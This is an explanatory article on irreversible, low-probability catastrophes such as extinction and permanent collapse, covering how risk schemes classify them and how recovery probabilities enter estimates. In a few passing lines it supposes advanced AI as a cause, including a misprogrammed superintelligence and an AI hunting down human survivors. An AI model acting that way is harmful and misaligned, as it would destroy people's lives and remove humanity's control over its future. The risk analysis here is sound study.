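# Irreversible, low-probability catastrophes: how they are classified, weighed and estimated, and how the methods are applied to advanced AI

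## What irreversible, low-probability catastrophes are and why they are studied apart

An irreversible, low-probability catastrophe is a disaster that is unlikely in any given year but would do extreme harm that no realistic later action could undo or compensate for. Human extinction is the clearest case. Others are a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never rebuild and a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Possible causes include asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence. Philosophers, economists and risk analysts study these disasters separately because the usual ways of handling danger work badly when there are no past cases to count and no chance to learn from the first one.

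The label "low-probability" fits a single hazard over a short period better than it fits all hazards over a century. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), a former Oxford research centre, pointed out that dangers accumulate even if they are improbable in any one year. An event with a constant yearly chance of 0.1% has about a 9.5% chance of happening within a century. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) reported that people who had examined all the dangers to humanity's future together typically put the total risk at 10–20% for this century, though he added that such figures rely heavily on subjective judgement.

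### The basic terms

Probability, in this field, mostly means degree of belief, or how confident a reasonable person should be that something will happen, given the evidence. The estimates for the asteroid 2024 YR4 show how this confidence changes with new evidence. Astronomers discovered the asteroid on 27 December 2024 and soon saw that it might hit the Earth eight years later. On 18 February 2025 the estimated chance reached 3.1%, the highest on record for an object of that size or larger, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). One more night of observations cut it to 1.5%. Within a week the International Asteroid Warning Network, or IAWN (2025), put it at 0.004%, about 1 chance in 26,000. Data from the James Webb Space Telescope a year later rule out any impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least a century, according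 to Farnocchia's *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (2026).

The asteroid did nothing unusual in those weeks. Only the astronomers' knowledge changed, and the European Space Agency described how in ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025). Early observations leave a wide band of possible orbits. As new ones narrow the band while the Earth still lies inside it, a growing share of the remaining orbits end in a collision, so the probability climbs. Then the band shrinks away from the Earth and the probability drops to almost nothing. (ESA's own figure peaked at 2.8% on the day NASA's stood at 3.1%, so two competent teams can hold slightly different degrees of belief about the same rock.)

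On this understanding, a risk can be real for the people who face it even if the disaster was impossible all along, because they have to make decisions based on what they know at the time. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, counts the first atomic test as such a case because there was some concern at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He later gives the example of a cave that has no lion in it but is still unsafe for someone who cannot tell whether a lion is there.

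Severity is how bad an outcome would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is. A pandemic that kills 10 million people is more severe than an earthquake that kills 10,000, even if the earthquake is much more likely. Usage varies, however, and *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), a volume that helped to define the subject, includes probability in severity.

Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1-in-1,000 chance of 10 million deaths comes to 10,000 expected deaths, the same as an earthquake certain to kill 10,000. Risk analysts generally define risk in this way, as probability times magnitude. A global catastrophe can therefore be a substantial risk even when its probability is low, as Seth Baum (2009) noted in a review of the 2008 volume.

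A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity could recover. An influenza pandemic like that of 1918 is an example. Bostrom and Cirkovic exclude a disaster that causes 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage and include one that causes 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, but they leave the threshold between these vague. Their partial list of past catastrophes that meet this standard includes the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward.

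An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An asteroid large enough to leave no survivors would pose one, but 2024 YR4, which is between 40 and 90 metres wide, threatened at most severe damage to a local region. Existential risks are a small, extreme subset of global catastrophic risks. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord does not count even a new dark age as an existential catastrophe if it would one day end. He also said in an interview for Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) that COVID-19 was not a plausible existential threat.

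That boundary can sound callous. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that even the worst catastrophes so far, including both world wars, were "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. He also wrote that calling a disaster endurable does not make it acceptable. The category depends on whether humanity could recover from a disaster, not on how much its victims suffered. Philosophers still argue over the exact wording of the definition. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves asks, among other things, whether it should be based on lost potential or lost expected value.

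### Two risks with the same expected deaths

Comparing two hypothetical disasters shows why permanence gets so much attention. About 8.3 billion people are alive in 2026, according to StatisticsTimes' *World population*. Suppose a plague has a 10% chance of happening this century and would kill a tenth of them, or 830 million people, while an asteroid impact has a 1% chance and would kill all 8.3 billion. Multiplying each death toll by its probability gives 83 million expected deaths in both cases. Someone who counted only those deaths would have no reason to spend more on preventing the impact than the plague.

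The loss can also include births that the disaster prevents. About 132.5 million people are born each year, according to StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* (2026). For simplicity, this example assumes that the number would stay the same without a disaster. It also assumes that births are a tenth lower for fifty years after the plague, while the survivors rebuild, and then return to the old level. After the impact there are no births. The expected loss, again weighted by 10% and 1%, grows as follows.

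| Years after the disaster | Expected births lost, plague | Expected births lost, impact |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66 million | 66 million |
| 1,000 | 66 million | 1.3 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 66 million | 1.3 trillion |

The two risks are also equal on this measure for the first fifty years. After that, only the impact's toll keeps growing, and it does so indefinitely. According to Ord, a mammalian species typically lasts roughly a million years, and he expects the Earth to stay habitable for about a billion.

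The numbers are only illustrative, because births will not stay constant and demographers expect the world's population to be shrinking by the 2080s. If the survivors of the plague never rebuilt, and births stayed a tenth lower for good, the two columns would match in every row, as they do in the top one. The entire gap between them therefore comes from recovery. A catastrophe with survivors is less bad in the long run only if the survivors rebuild, and how likely they are to do so is a hard empirical question.

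The impact in the table is twenty thousand times worse only if people who never come to exist count as a loss, and philosophers disagree about whether they do. Bostrom and Cirkovic say that how much worse an existential catastrophe would be than a lesser global one depends very sensitively on the weight given to possible future people.

### When the first error is the last

A second reason for studying permanent disasters separately, which does not depend on counting future people, is that societies cannot recover from them and do better next time. Societies learn to manage danger mostly by suffering harm. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists hazards that have shaped human instincts and institutions: dangerous animals, poisonous foods, car accidents, earthquakes, influenza, the chemical leak at Bhopal and the reactor at Chernobyl. In each case people could "see what happens, limit damages, and learn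 from experience". Such disasters recurred, and people developed better habits and rules after each one.

This method works only if somebody survives the error and the lesson can be used later. People seldom notice these conditions because they nearly always hold. Extinction leaves nobody to learn anything. People living under a permanent tyranny may understand precisely what went wrong, but they cannot repair it.

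Bostrom concludes that people must anticipate kinds of existential threat that have never materialised, act decisively against them, and accept the moral and economic costs before any disaster has shown that they were justified. He doubts that existing institutions can do this, because they grew out of experience with other sorts of risk, and fear is likely to be a poor guide to dangers that nobody has witnessed. Protection against extinction also benefits everyone, including those who pay nothing towards it, so markets will tend to supply too little. Ord states the most demanding version of the resulting standard, which is that humanity needs institutions that ensure it never suffers even one such catastrophe.

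The argument rules out learning from the final disaster itself, but people can still learn from smaller disasters of the same kind. Bostrom grants in a footnote that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of a species-destroying one. People can also learn from near misses. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo while an American warship was dropping depth charges around them. The political officer agreed. On the three other submarines sent to Cuba, that would have been enough for a launch, but B-59 happened to carry the commander of the flotilla, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. Ord tells the story to show how narrowly humanity has escaped, but it also shows the limits of learning from near misses. The episode came to light only decades later, and Ord admits that nobody knows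 exactly what would have happened if Arkhipov had agreed; the captain might still have held back.

The advice to act before the evidence is in offers little guidance, because almost any new technology might, for all anyone can prove, go terribly wrong. Bostrom and Cirkovic also warn that a policy that reduces one risk may create new hazards and raise the overall level of risk. The failure of trial and error is a good reason to look ahead, but it does not settle how much anyone should give up to avoid a particular danger.

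### How the field grew

The idea that humanity could die out for natural reasons is recent. According to *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history by Beard and Torres (2024), most naturalists denied that any species could go extinct until the French zoologist Georges Cuvier, who died in 1832, showed that elephant-like bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. Some novelists imagined human extinction early, among them Mary Shelley in *The Last Man* (1826). Scientists became alarmed with the arrival of nuclear weapons. Veterans of the American bomb project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and ten years later a manifesto by Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race.

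In his 2002 paper, Bostrom gave these scattered worries a common name and definition. He also extended them well beyond nuclear war to engineered viruses, self-replicating machines and a "badly programmed superintelligence", an AI that is far cleverer than people and has the wrong goal because its makers made a mistake.

*Global Catastrophic Risks* followed in 2008, with contributions from specialists on volcanoes, comets, pandemics, climate, insurance and totalitarianism, and a chapter on AI by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its editors questioned whether such different subjects belonged in one book and gave two reasons for grouping them. First, a large asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war would all throw soot and aerosols into the atmosphere and alter the climate, so research on one bears on the others. Second, attention and money are scarce, and people who study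 one danger at a time cannot tell whether they have picked the right one.

Ord's *The Precipice* introduced the subject to general readers in 2020. He dates humanity's power to destroy itself from the first atomic bomb, and he argues that engineered diseases and advanced AI may threaten it more in the coming century than nuclear war or climate change. Beard and Torres describe three waves of research up to 2020. Researchers in the first wave expected technology to transform the human species. The second was tied to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. Researchers in the third study how global systems fail and are less interested in ethics. The waves overlap, and many scholars have moved between them. Since 2020, much of the work has focused on advanced AI. Researchers have surveyed experts and modeled how an AI catastrophe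 might unfold, while legislators and AI companies have begun to write limits on catastrophic risk into law and company policy.

Researchers have to answer three questions about these catastrophes: how bad and how permanent the outcome would be, how much weight it should receive against ordinary goods that are certain and near, and how likely it is. People who agree on every fact can still disagree about the second question, since some always multiply value by probability, some put avoiding the worst case first, and some doubt that the far future should affect present choices much. The evidence for answering the third varies by risk. Researchers can estimate the probability of an asteroid impact by counting craters and measuring orbits. Bostrom and Cirkovic thought there was no rigorous scientific way to assign a probability to a serious terrorist attack with biological weapons in the next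 decade, so analysts had to rely on analogy, plausibility and judgement. Bostrom and Cirkovic still thought it "misplaced scientism" to study only the risks with good data, because that would leave out many of the largest.

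## How catastrophes are classified by severity

The severity of a catastrophe depends on how many people it harms, how badly and for how long. Researchers have combined these features into schemes that classify some disasters differently. Three hypothetical cases illustrate the differences. The first is a nuclear war between two neighbouring countries that kills 50 million people, nearly all of them inside those countries. The second is a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, about 830 million people, after which the survivors rebuild. The third is human extinction.

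### Bostrom's grids

Several later schemes start from Bostrom's 2002 grid. One axis is scope, the size of the group at risk, which can be personal, local or global. The other is intensity, how badly the group would fare, which can be endurable or terminal. People can recover from an endurable disaster or find ways to cope with it. A terminal disaster either kills them or permanently cripples them, leaving them far less chance of living the life they want. An existential risk is both global and terminal.

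Bostrom uses "terminal" to cover more than death. He counts a life sentence in prison as terminal for one person and permanent enslavement as terminal for a group, because neither the person nor the group can recover what they have lost.

Bostrom wrote that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk, because it would not permanently thwart humanity's potential, though it might be a local terminal risk for the cities most likely to be hit. A pandemic that humanity survives is global and endurable. The same category includes moderate global warming and a worldwide recession, which Bostrom gives as examples, and even a plague that kills 99% of humanity if the remaining 1% eventually rebuild. The grid clearly separates extinction from other disasters but has no way to rank the ones that humanity could survive.

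In 2008, Bostrom and Cirkovic expanded the grid with an "imperceptible" intensity, for harms as small as the loss of one hair, and a "trans-generational" scope, for harm to every generation that could come to exist. They put the 1918 influenza pandemic in the global, endurable box, where the 10% pandemic would presumably also belong.

In the 2013 version, Bostrom renames the other axis severity, meaning how badly the affected people fare, regardless of their number. Its levels are imperceptible, endurable and crushing. A crushing harm causes death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. He also expands scope to five levels by adding two above global. Trans-generational harm affects numerous generations, and pan-generational harm affects all or almost all future ones. An existential risk is both pan-generational and crushing.

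The change separates permanence from severity. One of Bostrom's examples is an "ephemeral global tyranny", which is crushing for those who live under it but only global in scope. If the tyranny lasted forever, it would be no harsher on any one person, but it would move up the scope axis and become an existential catastrophe. The grid also has room for losses that are permanent but slight, such as the extinction of one species of beetle, whereas the 2002 scheme treated all irreversible harm as severe by definition.

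The nuclear war sits next to genocide in the 2013 grid, as a local and crushing harm. The pandemic's column depends on whether one considers the victims or the species. It is crushing for the 830 million people who die but endurable for humanity as a whole, whereas extinction is crushing for both.

### Four classes of existential catastrophe

Bostrom's 2013 paper also divides existential catastrophes into four classes, replacing the bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers of his 2002 paper. The new classes all refer to technological maturity, meaning productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level.

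Human extinction means humanity dies out before reaching that level. Bostrom uses "humanity" for all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so descendants who evolved or redesigned themselves into another species would still count as humanity.

Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Civilisation might collapse for good, level off, or repeatedly collapse and recover until the species dies out. Bostrom thinks an endless cycle is less plausible over longer periods, because some civilisation would eventually advance beyond it or fail to recover.

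In a flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity but achieves only a small part of what it could have, and can never correct this. Bostrom imagines a rich future in which people have been replaced by machines that are not conscious, so nobody is there to enjoy the wealth. In another version, things go well at first but are bound to decay, perhaps because humanity has split into factions that can never reunite.

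Subsequent ruination occurs when humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later events permanently ruin them. Bostrom includes it mainly for completeness, because people today can do little about it beyond helping humanity reach maturity in good condition. He suggests that the main danger after that point might be a hostile encounter with extraterrestrials. If humanity achieves a reasonably large part of its potential before dying out because the universe can no longer sustain it, he calls that an existential success.

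These classes make the word "existential" cover much more than extinction. If civilisation levelled off at roughly today's standard of living and people lived in moderate comfort until the sun made the Earth uninhabitable, that would be permanent stagnation, and so an existential catastrophe in the same sense as an asteroid impact with no survivors. Anyone who cares less than Bostrom about what advanced technology could add will find this hard to accept. Bostrom grants that the concept is partly evaluative. Whether humanity has died out or stagnated is a purely factual question, but calling a technologically mature future flawed or ruined requires a view about what is valuable.

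The United States Congress chose a much narrower definition. Its Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 restricts existential risk to outcomes that result in human extinction, according to *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study that the research organisation RAND carried out under the act. The law's definition therefore excludes a permanent world tyranny, which Bostrom counts as existential. The threshold for extinction is also unclear, since some researchers use the word once fewer than 5,000 people are left, according to the RAND study.

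As described, the war and the pandemic fit none of the four classes. Either could become a case of permanent stagnation if the survivors never rebuilt, so the classification depends on the recovery probability, which is the chance that humanity avoids a permanent loss after a catastrophe.

### Counting deaths and dollars

A numerical cut-off is easier to apply than a grid. The best known is 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. Bostrom and Cirkovic gave these figures as an illustration and saw no need for a precise cut-off, but Baum's review of their book presented the figures as their definition. A later paper for the United Nations disaster-reduction office, which Willis and colleagues quote, uses the same figures as a simple threshold.

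*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues for the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation, sets a much higher threshold. Its definition, as quoted by ScienceAlert, requires "the deaths of approximately a tenth of the world's population" or a comparable impact. A tenth of today's population is about 830 million people.

Many historical disasters meet the lower standard for a global catastrophe but not the higher one, which is the death of one person in ten. The 1918 influenza met only the lower standard, killing as many as one person in twenty, according to HuffPost. The same article puts the Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian nearer to one in six, which meets both standards. Neither world war killed close to one person in ten.

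The imaginary nuclear war also meets the lower standard but not the higher one. It devastates only two countries, and Bostrom and Cirkovic ask for damage on a global scale. But their own list of past global catastrophes includes the An Shi and Taiping rebellions, both fought in China, so in practice they seem to give more weight to the number of deaths than to where they occur. The Global Challenges Foundation's website has a looser description, which gives no number and refers to threats to large populations "across multiple continents". A war between neighbours could fall outside that description however many people it killed.

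Willis and colleagues raise several problems with the lower cut-off. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, but nobody means to count either as a global catastrophe. They infer that people who use the cut-off have in mind something new and sudden, which would seem to exclude slow harms such as those of climate change. The cut-off also counts only deaths and financial losses, so it misses the breakdown of governments and the loss of much that makes life good. They keep it as one measure among several. Lawmakers who regulate AI also need cut-offs, and have set some of them far lower.

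Both cut-offs also put extinction in the same category as a pandemic from which humanity recovers, which is a worse problem for classifying irreversible disasters. A permanent global tyranny established without bloodshed would have a death toll of zero, so it would qualify only if someone judged its impact "comparable".

### Irreversibility as a separate criterion

Specialists in industrial and environmental hazards had met the problem of permanence before Bostrom drew his grid. Klinke and Renn (1999), in *Prometheus Unbound*, built on their work for a German government advisory council on global environmental change and proposed eight criteria for evaluating a risk. Two are the usual ones, the extent of the damage and its probability. The others are:

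- incertitude, the uncertainty that remains after someone has estimated the probability
- ubiquity, how widely the damage spreads
- persistency, how long it lasts
- irreversibility, whether anyone can restore the earlier state
- delay, the time between the initial event and the harm
- mobilisation, how much conflict and public alarm the risk provokes

Persistency differs from irreversibility because long-lasting damage can sometimes be undone. A cleared hillside may stay bare for decades and still be restorable, and Klinke and Renn give reforestation as an example of possible restoration. Most other schemes provide no way to record this difference.

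Eight criteria can be combined in very many ways. Klinke and Renn looked for combinations that occur in practice and in which at least one criterion reaches an extreme. They arrived at six classes, which they named after figures and objects from Greek myth.

| Class | Typical pattern | Main way of managing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Huge damage, very low probability, both fairly well known | Scientific risk assessment |
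| Cyclops | Large and fairly well-known damage, uncertain probability | Scientific risk assessment |
| Pythia | Damage and probability both uncertain | Precaution |
| Pandora's box | Widespread, lasting and irreversible damage, often poorly understood | Precaution |
| Cassandra | Large and probable damage after a long delay | Public discussion |
| Medusa | Little danger in experts' eyes, great public alarm | Public discussion |

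Nuclear war fits the Cyclops class best, because the effect of a bomb on a city is predictable but the decision to use one is not. A natural pandemic probably belongs there too. Extinction has no class of its own, so its classification depends on the cause. An asteroid would come under the Sword of Damocles, because astronomers can estimate both the damage and the odds, while an untried technology would come under Pythia.

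Klinke and Renn score irreversibility separately, but it decides a risk's class only for Pandora's box. A reactor accident and an asteroid impact that causes human extinction can therefore both fall in the Sword of Damocles class. The classes can still serve their purpose, which is to help officials choose how to manage a risk, because that choice can depend more on how much is known about a danger than on how bad it would be.

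### RAND's grid of extent and evidence

In a RAND study for the Department of Homeland Security, Willis and colleagues assessed AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes, and plotted them on two axes. The horizontal axis shows the geographic extent of the consequences, from regional to global, and the vertical axis shows the quality of the evidence available for managing the risk. They describe the placements as qualitative.

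Neither axis measures how badly people would fare or whether they could recover. Willis and colleagues cover deaths, economic loss and the stability of institutions elsewhere in the study, and use the grid to help decide what governments should do. They recommend plans and strategies where the evidence is adequate, and where it is poor, research along with planning that can adapt to uncertainties that research will not remove.

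The grid also splits some hazards into several entries. Asteroids appear three times, because one about 30 metres across could devastate a city, one of about 300 metres a country, and one of about 3,000 metres the whole world. Pandemics appear twice, because there is strong evidence about natural outbreaks and little about engineered ones. The imaginary pandemic, which kills 830 million people, could therefore go in either place, depending on whether it was natural or engineered. Extinction risks are spread even more widely across the grid, because asteroids have left craters to count, whereas the study found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling on AI. The grid shows global nuclear war but not regional nuclear war, which would belong further to the left. The direct effects of nuclear war are well understood, but the indirect effects are much less so.

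### Torres's objections and the place of permanence

*A New Typology of Risks* (Torres, 2015) contains the most detailed criticism of Bostrom's approach, chiefly of the 2008 version. Torres points out that the scope axis mixes space with time. Personal, local and global describe how many people suffer at a given moment, while trans-generational describes how long the harm goes on. A single axis cannot show a harm that is confined to one family but never ends, such as a survivable mutation that each generation passes on to the next.

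Ageing is hard to classify for the same reason. It kills everyone, but the species survives. Bostrom and Cirkovic put a question mark beside it. Torres also objects that "imperceptible" is only a mild form of "endurable", so the two should not be listed as separate categories.

The objection most relevant to irreversible disasters is that the 2008 definition counts permanence twice. A trans-generational harm already affects every future generation, and a terminal harm kills or *permanently* reduces quality of life. The objection is partly answered if "terminal" refers to permanence within a single life and "trans-generational" to permanence across the whole sequence of lives, a distinction that Bostrom's later example of a short-lived tyranny makes clear. But readers have to infer this from the examples, and Torres is right that the labels invite confusion, since people can survive a "terminal"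 catastrophe under the 2008 definitions.

To fix this, Torres adds a third axis. Intensity is either endurable or terminal, in the dictionary sense of ending something. Spatial scope is personal, local or global. Temporal scope is either generational, lasting one or a few generations, or trans-generational, which is roughly permanent. Extinction is global, terminal and trans-generational. A world tyranny that nobody can overthrow is global, endurable and trans-generational. Torres would still call it existential if it were bad enough, because humanity could neither recover nor learn from it.

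This is clearer, but it has no level for a dark age that lasts a thousand years and then ends, which would be too long for "generational" and too short for "trans-generational". Bostrom's 2013 grid does have a level for it, although the grid mixes space and time.

| Scheme | Regional nuclear war | 10% pandemic | Extinction | Where permanence comes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Local, terminal | Global, endurable | Global, terminal | Part of intensity |
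| Bostrom, 2013 | Local, crushing | Global, endurable or crushing | Pan-generational, crushing | Mostly part of scope |
| 10 million deaths | Counts | Counts | Counts | Nowhere |
| A tenth of humanity | Does not count | Just counts | Counts | Nowhere |
| Klinke and Renn | Cyclops | Cyclops, if natural | Depends on the cause | Separate criterion |
| Willis and colleagues | Regional, mixed evidence | Global, evidence depends on origin | Global, evidence depends on cause | Not on the grid |
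| Torres | Local, terminal, generational | Global, endurable, generational | Global, terminal, trans-generational | Separate axis |

The schemes differ most on the nuclear war, which is a global catastrophe under one scheme and a local disaster under several others. The schemes that classify outcomes differ little on extinction, but it has no fixed place in the two that classify hazards.

Treating permanence as a separate criterion makes it possible to ask whether a slight but permanent loss is worse than a terrible but reversible one. The 2002 grid rules out this question by defining irreversible harm as terminal. However, eight criteria are much harder to remember than a two-by-three grid with one marked corner.

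### What sorting by hazard hides

Another objection applies to any list organized by hazards such as asteroids, wars and plagues. Researchers who draw on disaster studies, which covers events such as floods, earthquakes and famines, argue that a hazard is only part of a risk. The harm also depends on exposure (who and what is in the hazard's path) and vulnerability (how easily they are harmed). A list of hazards implies that each catastrophe has a single trigger that leads directly to ruin.

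The imaginary nuclear war's toll of 50 million, for example, was an assumption. If smoke from the burning cities dimmed the sun and harvests failed abroad, the final toll would depend on how much food countries had stored, whether exporters kept selling, and how many people relied on imports. The same attack could remain a regional disaster or kill more people than the 10% pandemic. Bostrom and Cirkovic themselves noted that much of the damage from many destructive events comes from second-order effects on social order.

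Geographic extent is also a poor guide to who suffers. Willis and colleagues observe that definitions like Bostrom's leave out how harm is distributed, although poorer and more vulnerable communities usually have fewer means to prevent a disaster or recover from one.

Hazard lists are useful because they make it easier to assign responsibility. Astronomers can search for asteroids and health agencies can watch for outbreaks, but it is hard to say whose job it is to make civilisation less fragile. Vulnerability also matters less for the most severe catastrophes. Everyone on Earth is exposed to a large enough asteroid, and deflecting it would do more good than storing grain.

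The objection is strong below that level, because one disaster can make people more vulnerable to the next. Willis and colleagues note that a collapse of civilisation could leave the survivors unable to stop an asteroid, or leave them with nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. A catastrophe that every scheme in the table classes as survivable could therefore lead to extinction.

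## What makes a loss permanent, and the chance of recovery

Every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs in only one direction. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) gives the example of someone who plays tennis instead of working and can never have that afternoon back. Permanence alone doesn't make a loss serious, since nobody takes special measures to protect wisdom teeth. Whether a loss can be reversed also often depends on how much people will pay to restore what was lost. Sunstein therefore identifies two separate ideas that people have in mind when they treat irreversible harm as a special category.

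One meaning of irreversibility comes from economics and concerns lost flexibility. An irreversible act removes choices that people might want back once they know more. A firm cannot recover money spent advertising a failed product, but it can resell bonds it has bought. Greenhouse gases that stay in the air for centuries similarly narrow the choices of later generations. It can make sense to pay extra to keep such choices open. This is the idea behind quasi-option value, the extra value of delaying an irreversible act while one may still learn more.

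The other idea, from environmental ethics, concerns the loss of something unique. If tigers die out, no money or other animal can replace them. An artificial channel would be a poor substitute for a wild river, because people valued the river partly for its origins and history. Sunstein does not conclude that such things are infinitely valuable, and points out that parents take only some of the precautions they could to protect their children. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he adds that a loss can be irreparable even when something can be done about it, if the remedy is not enough.

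Human extinction is irreversible in both senses, but other disasters may fit only one. A permanent tyranny that preserved every forest and museum would still take away humanity's choices. A plague that wiped out one small people and its language would destroy something unique but barely reduce the options of the rest of humanity. The usual definition of existential risk is closer to the first sense, the loss of choices, because it emphasizes lost potential.

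Neither idea yields a simple rule against irreversible acts, because acting and not acting may both cause irreversible losses. Sunstein's example is a country that replaces coal with nuclear power to slow climate change and so takes on other lasting dangers.

### The recovery probability

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set out how the chance of recovery enters the total risk. They wrote about AI, but the arithmetic works for any cause. A permanent loss can follow a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, or it can come about without one, so the total has two parts:

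*chance of permanent loss = chance of catastrophe × (1 − recovery probability) + chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe*

They put no numbers into the formula, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe this century is 2%, the probability of recovering from it is 90%, and the chance of a permanent loss without any catastrophe is 0.1%. The chance of a catastrophe without recovery is then 2% × 10%, or 0.2%, and adding the 0.1% gives a total chance of permanent loss of 0.3%. The next table changes only the recovery probability.

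| Recovery probability | Permanent loss after a catastrophe | Permanent loss without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 0% | 2% | 0.1% | 2.1% |

The chance of catastrophe is the same in every row, but the total in the last row is more than seventeen times the total in the first. Someone who knew the exact chance of a catastrophe but nothing about the chance of recovery would still know very little about existential risk. When the chance of recovery is above 95%, most of the remaining risk comes from losses that occur without a prior catastrophe.

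Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes: extinction, loss of the capacity to sustain a civilisation, and loss of people's influence over their own future. The recovery probability is the chance of avoiding all three after a catastrophe. Multiplying the three separate chances gives this probability only if the outcomes are independent, which is unlikely when the same damage can cause all three. If the chance of avoiding each outcome were 95%, the chance of avoiding all three could be from 85% to 95%, depending on how often the outcomes occur together.

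A claim that a loss is permanent needs a reason why society could not recover in any realistic way. Failure to recover by a particular date is not proof, because the society might still recover later. It could also recover without rebuilding today's institutions.

The recovery probability can also be a misleading measure of progress. In the example, there is a 1.8% chance of a catastrophe that humanity recovers from and a 0.2% chance of a permanent one. Suppose new safeguards prevent half of the recoverable catastrophes and a quarter of the permanent ones, reducing these chances to 0.9% and 0.15%. The world is safer, but the recovery probability has fallen from 90% to about 86% because the safeguards prevented a larger share of the recoverable catastrophes.

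### Three layers of defence

The chance of a catastrophe can be broken down further. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence that a danger must get through before it kills everyone. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from growing to a global scale. Resilience stops a global catastrophe from ending in extinction, whether at once or long afterwards. The chance of extinction from a given danger is then

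*p = c × g × e*

where *c* is the chance that it causes a catastrophe at all, *g* the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the chance that the global catastrophe then leads to extinction.

The 2% in the earlier example might combine a 10% chance of an initial catastrophe (*c*) with a 20% chance that it then becomes global (*g*). If *e* is 10%, the chance of extinction is 0.2%. Unlike the recovery probability, *e* does not account for cases where people survive under a permanent tyranny. Halving any of the three factors halves the chance of extinction, so cutting *c* from 10% to 5% reduces the risk more than cutting *g* from 20% to 15%, although both are cuts of five percentage points. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which factor they can halve the most times with a given amount of money.

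For a large asteroid, *g* is close to 1, because the damage is never small enough to contain. Money spent on response would do little, so they recommend deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. Where every layer has a decent chance of working, a large budget should usually cover all three, because the cheapest improvements to any one layer soon run out.

They also classify dangers by how they might get through the last layer. A gamma-ray burst could reach everywhere people live, and people could carry a virus with them. An AI or a human group might hunt down survivors. Other dangers work indirectly. A nuclear war could cause a long winter in which crops fail. It could also leave the survivors permanently without the technology to stop a later disaster.

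The formula covers one danger at a time and leaves out how dangers and defences affect one another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. The airport was congested with traffic diverted by a terrorist attack at another airport, so planes could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

### Whether civilisation would rebuild

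The case that some people would survive a global catastrophe is stronger than the case that their descendants would rebuild. People live all over the planet, and some are cut off from outside contact for months at a time or have food stored for years. A 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, found it unclear how plausible nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage are as causes of extinction, though all three could do enormous harm. Rebuilding also has some encouraging precedents, since societies recovered from the Black Death and other civilisations arose after earlier ones collapsed.

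But those collapses were regional, and people elsewhere kept their crops, tools and knowledge. After a worldwide collapse, there might be no region that had kept them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think it plausible that civilisation would never recover, or would recover only in a frailer form.

*No Place to Hide?* (2026) compared how well different places would withstand nuclear war, asteroid impacts, large eruptions, pandemics, large cyberattacks and events that disable electrical equipment. No place was resilient against all of them. Australia did well in the widest range of scenarios, but it would still depend on continued trade and international cooperation. The features that helped most often were isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good government and decentralisation, though these can conflict with one another. Features that protect a place from the immediate impact can also differ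 from those that help it cope with longer-term consequences, so the places with the most survivors might not be the best places to rebuild.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the chance of a permanent collapse an open question, and the answer affects priorities. Stored food and shelters matter a great deal if collapse would usually be permanent, but if survivors would nearly always rebuild, it makes more sense to concentrate on dangers that could kill everyone directly. No worldwide collapse has ever happened, so any figure for recovery, including the 90% above, is a judgement.

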